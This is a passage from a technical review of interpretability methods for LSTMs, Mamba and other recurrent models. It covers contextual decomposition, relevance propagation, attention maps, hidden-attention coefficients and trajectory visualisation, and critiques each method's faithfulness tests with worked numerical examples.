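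1. It lists the terms that feed each gate and the candidate. These come from $\beta_{t-1}$, $\gamma_{t-1}$, the current word and the bias. It then divides the value of the gate or candidate among these terms.
2. It multiplies out $i_t \odot g_t$ and $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. A product goes to $\beta^c_t$ if its factors come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias. Every other product goes to $\gamma^c_t$.
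3. It divides $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$, and multiplies both parts by the output gate to get $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$.
4. After the last word, the phrase's score is $u \cdot \beta_T$, where $u$ is the readout weights for the class.

Steps 1 and 3 need a way to divide the value of a nonlinear function among the terms of a sum. Since the terms have no natural order, the method averages over all orders, as in the Shapley value. For two terms, the share of the first is

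$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh(y_1) + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the phrase adds 2 to a cell's state and the other words add −1. The state is then 1, and its tanh is 0.76. The formula splits this 0.76 into 1.24 from the phrase and −0.48 from the other words.

Negation shows why a phrase needs its own score. To measure the interaction between "isn't" and "very interesting", the researchers score the whole phrase "isn't very interesting", then subtract the scores of the two parts. With invented scores of −0.5 for "isn't", +1.5 for "very interesting" and −2 for the whole phrase, the interaction is −2 − (−0.5) − 1.5 = −3, meaning the phrase scores 3 lower than the sum of its parts.

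The interaction comes from the products in step 2. When the chosen phrase is "very interesting", the state left by "isn't" is outside the phrase. If that state helps set a gate that scales the update from "interesting", the resulting product goes to γ. When the chosen phrase also includes "isn't", the same product goes to β.

The researchers collected negations from film reviews and computed these interactions for an LSTM trained to classify sentiment. Phrases such as "isn't a bad film" had clearly different scores from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". When the researchers did the same subtraction using occlusion, the two groups' scores overlapped around zero.

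Contextual decomposition also picked out phrases whose sentiment differed from that of the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. The researchers then tested longer phrases that made up one to two thirds of a film review and had the opposite sentiment to the review. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, where 1 means complete separation, to measure how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

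These tests use human labels for phrases that ignore the rest of the sentence. If an LSTM treats "favorite" after "used to be" as a sign of disappointment, a negative score may correctly describe the word's effect in that sentence. The tests therefore show that contextual decomposition recovers what a phrase means by itself, which is not always what the phrase contributed to the prediction.

Contextual decomposition doesn't completely isolate a phrase either. In the example with a cell state of 1, the phrase received 1.24, but it would have received only 0.96 if the other words had contributed 0 instead of −1. Saphra and Lopez (2020) point out this dependence on outside words in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*. In their analyses, the two parts added up with an average error below 0.001%, but they note that this check doesn't test whether the interactions were assigned to the correct part.

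Saphra and Lopez used the interactions to study how an LSTM combines words. For two words A and B, they computed

$$\frac{\lVert \beta_{AB} - (\beta_A + \beta_B)\rVert}{\lVert \beta_{AB}\rVert}$$

where $\beta_{AB}$ is the part of the hidden state due to both words together. This extends the negation subtraction from one score to the whole state. In an LSTM language model, words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure generally interacted more than words far apart in it, even when the researchers compared pairs separated by the same number of words. "Trick" and "questions", for example, are directly linked in "Socrates asked the student trick questions".

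### A test with known answers: adding and subtracting

Nobody knows how much a word truly contributes to a review classifier's prediction. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested the methods on arithmetic. Each step of a sequence supplied one number in one of two channels. Only two numbers were in the relevant channel, and the LSTM had to output their sum or, in a second task, the first minus the second. The other numbers did not affect the correct answer.

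For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs, each with only one memory cell, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. The LSTMs remained almost perfectly accurate when tested on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good method should give the two relevant numbers scores that rise and fall with their values, with the sign reversed for the number being subtracted, and should give the distractions a score of zero.

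| Method | Addition: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| Relevance propagation, signal takes all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
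| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |

Four methods recovered the numbers in addition, but only gradient times input and signal-takes-all also did so in subtraction. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, but to subtract, the LSTM has to remember whether it has already seen a relevant number, which it does with its gates.

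Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the training examples always contained two relevant numbers, and the network behaves unpredictably when one is missing. This may also explain why occlusion assigned three quarters of its scores to the distractions. Every step in training contained a nonzero number, so replacing even an irrelevant step with zeros gives the network an input unlike any in its training data. The researchers also suspect that the gates are saturated, which would make contextual decomposition's way of dividing them inaccurate.

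The test may favour signal-takes-all, which Arras had helped to devise. The test counts only the first number's own value as its contribution. But the second number counts as negative only because another number came before it, so the first number also influences how the network treats the second. A method that gave the first number credit for this would score worse. The researchers avoided a similar problem by leaving out the markers that earlier versions of the task had used to point out the relevant numbers, because nobody could say how much relevance a marker should receive.

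In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that relevance propagation, including signal-takes-all, scores worse on LSTMs with more memory cells. They suggest that larger LSTMs may store the numbers in their gates. For example, a candidate fixed at 1 and an input gate of 0.7 would write 0.7 to the cell. Signal-takes-all would credit whatever produced the candidate, even though the value came from the gate. An LSTM with a single cell has to pass the numbers through the candidate, where signal-takes-all can follow them. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a method works on an LSTM with hundreds of cells.

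### Removing words from reviews

Arras and colleagues also tested a larger network, an LSTM with 60 units that processes film reviews in both directions and classifies their sentiment into five levels. They removed up to three words from each sentence that the network had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring word, and measured the fall in accuracy. They scaled the results so that removing random words counts as 0 and removing words in the order of occlusion's probability scores counts as 100. Signal-takes-all reached 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66 and the plain gradient 35.

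Occlusion is almost certain to do well on this test because it selects words by the effect of removing them. Relevance propagation nearly matched it without removing anything. Gradient times input had passed both arithmetic tests but did much worse than both methods here, possibly because the larger network saturates more often.

To see how relevance propagation handles negation, the researchers averaged its scores over 213 pairs like "not good" that the network classified as negative. For the negative class, the negating word averaged 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. Contextual decomposition would report each pair's interaction separately, but relevance propagation has to assign it to one of the words, and here most of it seems to go to the negating word.

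### Does the highest-scoring word match the grammar?

In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because "link" is singular. A network that predicts the verb's form from the preceding words should therefore depend mainly on "link". Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used this expectation to test explanation methods, which score each word's contribution to the prediction, on about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They counted a hit when a method gave the subject the highest score.

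When an LSTM predicted the correct verb form, relevance propagation and occlusion each identified the subject 86% of the time, as did a version of Murdoch and Szlam's per-step split that accounts for later forget gates. Gradient times input scored 73%. Gradient length scored 63%, worse than always choosing the last word before the verb (66%). On the three other recurrent networks tested, relevance propagation scored 90–91% and gradient times input scored 56–81%.

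Poerner and colleagues advise against the per-step split despite its good results, because it tracks information only through the additive memory and misses other routes. Their own method, LIMSSE, also failed here. It runs the network on random snippets of up to six words and fits a simple linear model to the results. It worked best on most of their topic and review tests, where short phrases usually give the answer, but a snippet of the words nearest the verb doesn't include a subject ten words away.

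The test assumes that a correct network relies on the subject, which Poerner and colleagues point out isn't always true. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. When the LSTM chose the wrong form, the word relevance propagation ranked highest was a noun matching that form in 52% of cases, compared with 12% for a random choice. These scores therefore help explain errors as well, but leave almost half of them without an obvious cause.

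Hao reversed the test in 2020. He assumed that relevance propagation works and used it to check whether an LSTM language model finds the subject, which the earlier test had assumed. He propagated the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is", so that the scores explained the choice between them. He used sentences built from templates and counted a hit when the subject's score had the largest absolute value.

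Across the templates, the hit rate rose with the model's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao concluded that the model chooses the verb by finding its subject. The correlation could also arise because harder templates tend to have more words that could receive the top score. The simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", have only two words before the verb, while those with an object relative clause, such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh", have six. From the first template to the second, accuracy fell from 100% to 69% and the hit rate from 65% to 16%.

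Even in the simplest sentences, "The" had the highest score in 35% of cases, although it can introduce both singular and plural nouns. Hao found that the scores of "the" and its noun often partly cancelled. According to his fitted line, when a noun scores 3, the noun and its "the" have a combined score of about 1.5, so "the" scores about −1.5. In this case, a score for the whole phrase is easier to interpret than separate scores for its words.

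### State-space models

*MambaLRP* adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, whose layers compute

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The update looks linear, but the model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input. The researchers began with gradient times input and looked for places where the total relevance changed on its way back through the network. They found three and corrected each one:

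- The activation function SiLU multiplies a number $x$ by $\sigma(x)$. The method treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which leaves a simple scaling.
- In the state update, the method treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants. The layer then behaves like the linear one-unit network, in which the contributions add up exactly.
- Each block multiplies the layer's output by a second signal computed from the same input. Gradient times input counts this product twice, as in the example of a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4. The method halves the gradient, so each factor receives half the relevance.

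Giving half the credit to the gate worked badly in the LSTM tests. In Mamba it worked better than treating one factor as a constant, probably because Mamba's gate isn't limited to values between 0 and 1 and so can carry content much as a signal does. The method then needs only one run of gradient times input on the modified computation.

In their faithfulness test, the researchers altered inputs in order of score, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. They tracked the predicted class's logit each time and measured the area between the two curves. A higher value means the scores ranked the inputs better. The values depend on the size of the logits, so readers can compare them within a column but not between columns.

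| Method | Mamba-2.8B, film reviews | Vim-S, images |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without the three corrections | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 4.715 |

Gradient times input did no better than random scores, although it had passed both arithmetic tests on one-cell LSTMs. Of the three corrections, the one to the state update mattered most. Removing it lowered the score on images from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing either of the others left the score above 4.

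The best ranking therefore came from ignoring how the inputs set $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. This is the same choice as signal-takes-all, and the money-bag objection applies here too. A word that made a layer erase its memory would act through $A_t$, and the method would give it no credit. Film reviews and photographs may contain few such cases, in which case the faithfulness scores would not reveal the problem.

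The researchers also used the method to see how far back in a text Mamba's predictions depend on, by having Mamba-130M continue documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the ten highest-scoring tokens were near the end of the document, but others were spread throughout it. For example, when the model predicted 1972 as an album's release year, earlier dates in the text received high scores.

In another test, they hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked a version of Mamba-2.8B to find it. The highest-scoring tokens were at the passkey's position. This is stronger evidence than the album example, because only the passkey could supply the answer. But the passkey was the only text that differed from the filler, so a method that highlighted unusual tokens might have found it too.

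## Can the flow be read from the network's own weights?

Some networks compute their prediction from a weighted sum over time steps. A researcher can plot those weights directly instead of estimating each input's effect with gradients or relevance scores. The best-known weights of this kind come from attention. In an encoder-decoder network without attention, the encoder's last hidden state has to carry everything the decoder needs. Attention lets the decoder use all of the encoder's hidden states. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) defines the decoder's additional input as

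$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on time step $t$. Attention weights are usually positive and add up to 1. The network computes them afresh for every sequence, whereas its learned weights stay fixed after training. An attention heat map has a column for each input step and a row for each output, so a classifier that predicts once produces a single row.

The meaning of an attention map depends on how the network sets the weights. In content-based attention, each weight depends on the encoder state it multiplies and on the decoder's previous state. Location-based attention sets the weights without using the encoder states, so a bright cell in its map can't mean that a state received a high weight because of its content.

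### Attention weights apply to states, not words

A bright cell at step 12 doesn't necessarily mean that the twelfth word mattered, because the weight multiplies $h_{12}$, which also carries information from the eleven words before it. In a bidirectional network, which reads the sequence in both directions, $h_{12}$ can carry information from every word in the text.

Reading the flow from the network's own weights can be misleading. Suppose the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ predicts with an attention-weighted sum of all four states instead of a copy of the last one. Two very different sets of attention weights, A and B, both give a prediction of 1.5.

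| Time step | Input | State | Weight in A | Contribution of this input in A | Weight in B | Contribution of this input in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Set B puts all its weight on steps 2 and 3, but the states at those steps, 2 and 1, came entirely from the input of 4 at step 1. To get an input's contribution, a researcher has to follow it into every later state that receives weight. In this network, the contribution of input $j$ is $\sum_{t \ge j} \alpha_t\, 0.5^{\,t-j}\, x_j$. An LSTM has no such simple formula, so each state would need its own decomposition. Input-cell attention avoids this problem by weighting the inputs rather than the states.

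### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers disagree about how much an attention map explains. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace titled their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) cite that paper and accept that attention alone is not an explanation, but they note that many explanation methods for transformers rely on it.

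One argument against attention maps is that different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. Weight sets A and B produce the same prediction but highlight completely different steps, so the prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one map to the other.

Defenders of attention can reply that a network must compute its weights by the same rule for every sequence. If the last input were 5 instead of 1, set A would give 5.5, but set B would still give 1.5. So finding alternative weights for one sequence doesn't show that a network could have learned to use them in general. A stricter test would train a second network to match the first one's predictions on the whole data set while using very different attention weights. One can also retrain the network with equal weights on all steps. If accuracy stays the same, the task doesn't require selective attention, and the original map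 probably reveals little about how the network solves it.

Comparing attention weights with gradients is less conclusive. A gradient can be close to zero for an input that determines the output, as in the saturated network discussed earlier. If the two disagree, the attention map or the saliency map may be wrong, or both may be correct because they measure different things.

### NeuroView-RNN: separate readout weights for every step

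Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, connected every hidden state directly to the final classifier. The logits are

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $V_t$ contains the readout weights for step $t$. Training sets these weights together with the rest of the network. Each class's logit is exactly the sum of one term per time step, apart from any bias. This works with a plain recurrent network, a GRU or an LSTM.

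The researchers tested the design on 20 time-series datasets and reported the best of three hidden sizes for each type of network. On 14 datasets, the best NeuroView network was more accurate than every ordinary network, including those that averaged their hidden states. It tied on three and lost on three. Some gains were large, such as on the Adiac dataset, where the LSTM's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.7%.

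The extra accuracy may come largely from the classifier rather than from better use of recurrence. For the Rock data, which has 2,844 time steps and four classes, an LSTM with 32 units has 128 readout weights in its ordinary form and 364,032 in its NeuroView form. A classifier of that size might do well on the raw series. The comparison included only recurrent networks, so it can't show how much the recurrent part adds.

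Barberan and colleagues plot the average readout weight at each time step, with a separate curve for each class. An average near zero can hide large weights of opposite sign on different units. The weights are also the same for every input, but a step's contribution depends on the state too. Even a very large weight contributes nothing to a prediction if the units it multiplies are at or below zero. Plotting the terms of the sum for a single input would avoid both problems.

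The curves also vary between networks trained on the same data. On the Chlorine Concentration data, the plain, GRU and LSTM networks had similar weights at the last few steps but different ones in the middle. On the InsectWingbeat data, initializing a GRU's recurrent matrix with normally distributed random numbers led to a very different curve from initializing it with an identity or orthogonal matrix. A peak therefore describes how one trained network processes the series, and another might classify the same series using different steps.

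To check whether the highlighted steps mattered, the researchers set the steps with the largest average weights to zero on the Chinatown data, which has 24 steps and two classes. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 72.7% with one step removed and to 43.9% with five, but rose to 89.5% with ten. The researchers explain the rise by noting that the later removals included steps with negative weights. This is plausible, since removing evidence on both sides can restore the balance between the classes, but it also means that the size of a weight doesn't show how much the network needs that step. The appendix describes the test as zeroing the input data, which would also change every later state, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the removed steps' own terms in the sum.

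Text is a harder case because the same position holds a different word in every review. The researchers used the first 1,000 words of each film review and padded shorter reviews with zeros. The NeuroView GRU was about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary GRU, for example 90.1% against 91.9% with one type of word vector. In the five top-scoring reviews for each class, the words in the ten highest-weighted positions included pronouns and prepositions, along with "bad" and "pointless" in negative reviews and "happy" and "perfect" in positive ones. This is weak evidence that the weights identify sentiment, because a strongly negative review is likely to contain negative words at almost any set of positions.

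Even a correct curve traces the prediction back only to the hidden states. If the term for step 300 is large, the word that caused it may be the 300th or the 20th. The design divides the logit exactly among the states, but it doesn't make any state easier to interpret.

### ParaRNN: a sum of small networks

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, divide the hidden state by component instead of by time step. Their network consists of many small recurrent networks, usually with two units each. All of them read the same inputs, but none receives the hidden state of another within a layer. A final matrix combines them:

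$$h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k\, h_t^{(k)}$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is the state of small network $k$, and $W_k$ is the part of the final matrix that multiplies it. In an ordinary network with 128 units, each unit can affect all the others at the next step. If the units are split into 64 separate pairs, a researcher can study each pair's memory separately.

The memory of a pair is easiest to describe without tanh, because it then depends only on the eigenvalues of the pair's 2 × 2 recurrent matrix. If the matrix has two different real eigenvalues, the influence of an input decays exponentially at the rates they set. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means halving at every step, as in the one-unit network. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the influence rises and falls like a fading wave. After $j$ steps, one coordinate of the pair keeps a fraction $\gamma^{j} \cos(j\theta)$ of an input that entered through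 that coordinate, where $\gamma$ sets the rate of decay and $\theta$ the speed of the wave.

For example, if the network reads hourly temperatures, $\gamma$ is 0.98 and $\theta$ is 15 degrees, a reading from 12 hours ago has a coefficient of −0.78 and one from 24 hours ago has 0.62, so the pair of units can follow a daily cycle. Cai and colleagues use pairs because a single unit with a fixed real coefficient can't produce this wave. In a simulation with data from an ordinary 128-unit network, the prediction error fell sharply when they increased the size of the small networks from one unit to two, but larger sizes helped little.

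The small networks' predictions were not noticeably worse on the paper's tasks. The table gives the percentage of sequences each network classified correctly.

| Task | Plain network: ordinary, ParaRNN | LSTM: ordinary, parallel | GRU: ordinary, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixels in shuffled order | 90.3, 93.9 | 94.2, 94.1 | 94.4, 94.7 |
| Colour photographs, pixel by pixel | 31.8, 36.4 | 66.4, 66.4 | 70.6, 70.1 |
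| Worm movements, 17,984 time steps | 43.3, 43.6 | 42.8, 43.6 | 42.8, 43.3 |

With tanh, the memory patterns are no longer exact. The one-step sensitivity is the eigenvalue times the slope of tanh, which depends on the input. Cai and colleagues note that a nonlinear activation can preserve the decay, speed it up or erase the memory entirely. Memory in a pair with an eigenvalue of 0.99 may therefore decay quickly if the pair's units are often saturated.

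The separation between components is also limited in a stacked network, because each small network in the second layer takes as input the states of all the small networks in the first. The forecasting models in the paper had two recurrent layers and used a feedforward network to combine the final states. If that feedforward network is nonlinear, its output is not a simple sum over components. The equation therefore describes a single layer with a linear combination better than it describes these models.

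Cai and colleagues also counted the memory patterns in ordinary trained networks and found only the simple decays and waves, not the more complicated patterns that arise from repeated eigenvalues. An untrained network would normally give the same result because, as they prove, a matrix of continuously distributed random numbers has repeated eigenvalues with probability zero. The finding therefore doesn't show that training favours simple patterns.

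ParaRNN doesn't divide the prediction among inputs either. Each pair reads the entire sequence, and its state combines everything it has read.

### The exact case: a linear recurrence

The prediction divides exactly among the inputs when the state update is linear. Consider

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

with $h_0 = 0$. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
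h_1 &= B_1 x_1\\
h_2 &= A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2\\
h_3 &= A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Each input enters through its own $B_j$ and is then multiplied by every later $A$. Multiplying by $C_t$ gives the coefficient of input $x_j$ in output $y_t$:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

When $j = t$, there are no $A$ factors, so the coefficient is $C_t B_t$. The coefficients form a table with a row for each output and a column for each input, like an attention map. In the one-unit network, $A$ is 0.5 and both $B$ and $C$ are 1, which gives the following table.

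| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row contains the sensitivities from the saliency map, and multiplying each by its input gives the contributions found earlier. These coefficients apply directly to the inputs, unlike attention weights over hidden states, because the calculation includes how each input passes through the states in between.

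If $A$, $B$ and $C$ never change, as in early state-space models, the same table applies to every sequence. A researcher can calculate it from the learned weights without running the network. But such a layer can't keep an important word longer than an unimportant one.

### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so each sequence has its own table. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived the coefficients above and used them to draw attention-like maps.

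Mamba computes a positive number $\Delta_t$ from the token at step $t$, and this number controls how much the layer forgets and writes. For one coordinate of the state, $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t a)$, where $a$ is a learned negative number, and $B_t$ is proportional to $\Delta_t$. If $a$ is −1, a hundred filler tokens with a $\Delta$ of 0.01 each would together leave 37% of the old state. A single token with a $\Delta$ of 3 would leave only 5% and would be written into the state far more strongly than a filler token. A map can therefore show a large coefficient for a distant word if the tokens after it caused little forgetting.

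Ali and colleagues compared the maps of Mamba-130m with those of Pythia-160m, a transformer of similar size. In both models, connections between distant tokens appeared mostly in the deeper layers. In image models, both kinds of map had bands linking patches directly above and below each other. The team also averaged the image models' maps over a test set and found that patches near the classification token influenced it more. This agrees with the preference for nearby inputs that Wang and colleagues found in Mamba's gradients.

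These maps don't show the sign or original scale of the coefficients. Transformer attention weights are positive, but Mamba's coefficients can be negative, meaning that an input pushes the output in the opposite direction. Ali and colleagues took absolute values, so a coefficient of −0.8 looks the same as one of 0.8. They also rescaled each map between its minimum and maximum, which can make weak connections look strong. They warn that some columns that appear active have very little activity in practice.

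There are also far too many maps to inspect, because each channel (each coordinate of the vectors the layer processes) has its own. One layer of the small image model Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels, while a layer of the comparable transformer has three attention heads. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) presents the larger number as an advantage because it allows finer tracking of one token's influence on another. *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) proposes using the maps to examine a model that learns to make decisions from recorded data.

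Similar maps don't prove that a recurrent model and a transformer use the same algorithm, because any linear recurrence can be written as such a table. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) provides more direct evidence for a simpler task. There, linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input, and their learned weights implemented an attention-based algorithm. The researchers could also construct an LSTM that implements attention, but only with a very specific configuration of weights, which they took as a hint that LSTMs may be less likely to learn such a solution.

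### What the coefficients miss when they depend on the input

The coefficients describe the sum exactly for one sequence, but they don't show what would happen if an input changed. Suppose the third input in the one-unit example erases the network's memory by setting $A_3$ to 0. The last row of the table becomes 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the prediction falls from 1.5 to 1. The third input has a value of 0, so its contribution is still 0 × 0.5 = 0, even though it caused the entire change.

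The map shows that the first input no longer reaches the output. A reader could find the token responsible by looking for the point where the coefficients drop. But a heatmap of contributions over the text would leave that token blank, for the same reason that signal-takes-all left the money bag blank. Changing the token and rerunning the model would reveal its effect.

### Adding the rest of the layer

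A Mamba layer contains more than the state update. Before the update, a short convolution mixes each token with a few earlier ones, and the activation function SiLU transforms the result. Afterwards, the layer multiplies the output by a gate that it computes from the same input. Ali and colleagues' basic coefficients cover only the state update. Wolf and colleagues included the other parts by writing the layer as a product of four matrices:

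$$y = G\,\alpha\,S\,M\,x$$

From right to left, $M$ is the convolution, $S$ is the activation, $\alpha$ is the table for the state update and $G$ is the gate. The activation can be written as a matrix because, for a given sequence, SiLU's factor $\sigma(z)$ is a number, which goes on the diagonal of $S$. Wolf and colleagues leave out biases and linear layers that don't move information between tokens. They also derive similar matrices for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent language models.

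To compare the maps, they masked pixels in order of score and measured an image model's accuracy as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. The map from the whole layer ranked pixels better than the average attention map from the state update alone in both masking orders. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 13.3 for the whole-layer map and 17.3 for the state-update map. Lower is better here, because removing important pixels should reduce accuracy quickly. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, where higher is better, the areas were 47.7 and 34.0.

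They also measured how well the maps separated the main object in a photograph from its background. The full version, combined with gradients, labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly. Leaving out the activation barely changed this, but leaving out the gate reduced it to 75.1% and leaving out the convolution reduced it to 70.0%. The state update alone reached 72.4%, so adding the gate and activation without the convolution made the map worse. This test rewards maps that match the object's outline, but a classifier may legitimately use the background, so the masking test is better evidence of what the model used.

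An exact formula need not describe linear behaviour, as the step that includes SiLU shows. Any activation can be rewritten as its input multiplied by a suitable number, as long as the input isn't zero. For tanh, that number is $\tanh(z)/z$, so the saturated network $h_t = \tanh(3\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ can also be written with coefficients. For the earlier sequence of a 3 followed by ten zeros, the first input has a coefficient of about 0.33 and accounts for the entire final state, although its gradient is almost zero. The coefficient identifies the source of the stored value but is useless for predicting the effect of a small change. This calculation is the same as relevance propagation.

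### Combining the maps of many layers

The maps describe one layer at a time, but a language model has dozens. After the first layer, the vector at position 12 no longer represents only the twelfth token, so a map from layer 20 has the same problem as attention over hidden states. Ali and colleagues combine the layers with a method called attention rollout. It averages the tables of all channels in a layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the connection that carries each token's vector past the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results:

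$$\rho = \prod_{\ell} \left( I + \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha^{(\ell,d)} \right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $d$ is the channel, and $D$ is the number of channels. The result is a single map from input tokens to final positions.

Averaging across channels before multiplying across layers can remove a real route from the map. Suppose there are two channels, and the first layer carries information from token 1 to token 2 with a coefficient of 1 in one channel and −1 in the other. The second layer carries it from token 2 to token 3 with the same two coefficients. The product is 1 in each channel, so token 3 receives information from token 1 through both. But the average coefficient in each layer is 0, so the rollout map shows no connection. Rollout also ignores the channel-mixing matrices and nonlinear operations between layers.

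Within a layer, MambaLRP uses the same coefficients, but it carries each channel's relevance back separately, including through the matrices that mix channels. This may partly explain why it ranked inputs better than attention maps combined with gradients did.

*LaTIM* (2025) also breaks down Mamba's computation into interactions between tokens and tests the results on copying, translation and retrieval-based generation. Its standard version has a small approximation error, which an exact variant removes. The paper suggests that Mamba may recall details from long texts poorly because it focuses on only a few of the relevant tokens and this focus decays with distance. Confirming an explanation drawn from such a map requires changing the connections in a running model and checking whether recall changes.

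## What does the path of the hidden state show about the computation?

A trajectory plot follows the whole hidden state, whereas a contribution map traces a prediction back to its inputs. The plot draws the state as one point per time step and joins the points in order, so a reader can see where the state slows down, turns or settles. If the network has 512 units, the state has 512 dimensions, and a researcher has to reduce them to two or three to plot the path.

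### Flattening the path

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components is like a shadow of the path. Straight lines stay straight, and two states that look far apart are at least that far apart in the full space, but two that look close may differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out.

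PCA also gives the share of the total variance that the plotted components capture. That share measures how much the states move, which may have little to do with the prediction. Suppose the hidden state moves between −1 and 1 along one direction as a line gets longer, and by only 0.05 along another to mark a negation. PCA will show the first direction and drop the second, even if the readout gives the second a hundred times the weight.

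Garcia and colleagues used t-SNE for their map of film-review states. This method converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that the probabilities match as closely as possible. It preserves neighbourhoods well, but two other features of the map are unreliable:

- The size of a cluster means little. The method adjusts each neighbourhood to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large.
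- The gap between clusters means little either. Two distant states have a neighbour probability near zero whether they are 10 units apart or 100, so almost nothing fixes how far apart the map puts them.

This helps explain the misleading jump that Garcia and colleagues pointed out on their map.

PCA can mislead in a different way when the points form a path. Suppose a state takes thousands of independent random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions. The path has no structure, yet its first component over time looks like half a cosine wave, its second like a full wave and its third like one and a half. Plotting the first against the second gives a smooth parabola. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. For a long walk in many dimensions, component $k$ captures a share of about

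$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Three components thus capture 83% of a path that is purely random, so neither a smooth arc nor a high share of variance is evidence of computation. Fitting PCA to states from many sequences at once is safer. Independent random walks would set off in different directions and spread the variance over many components.

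### Time steps and training epochs in one picture

These maps usually show a network after training. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, present a method, MM-PHATE, that shows changes along the sequence and over training together. A point in their picture is one unit at one time step in one epoch (a pass through the training data), rather than the state of the whole network. A 20-unit network sampled at 50 time steps and 100 epochs gives 100,000 points. The method works as follows:

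1. It describes each point by the unit's activations on a fixed set of sample inputs, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. It links each unit to the units with the most similar activations at the same time step and epoch.
3. It links each unit to itself at other time steps and epochs, with more weight where its activations are more similar. All other pairs get a weight of zero.
4. It treats the weights as the probabilities of a random walk from point to point, and compares two points by where walks of several steps from each of them lead.
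5. It places the points in two or three dimensions so that their distances match these comparisons as closely as possible.

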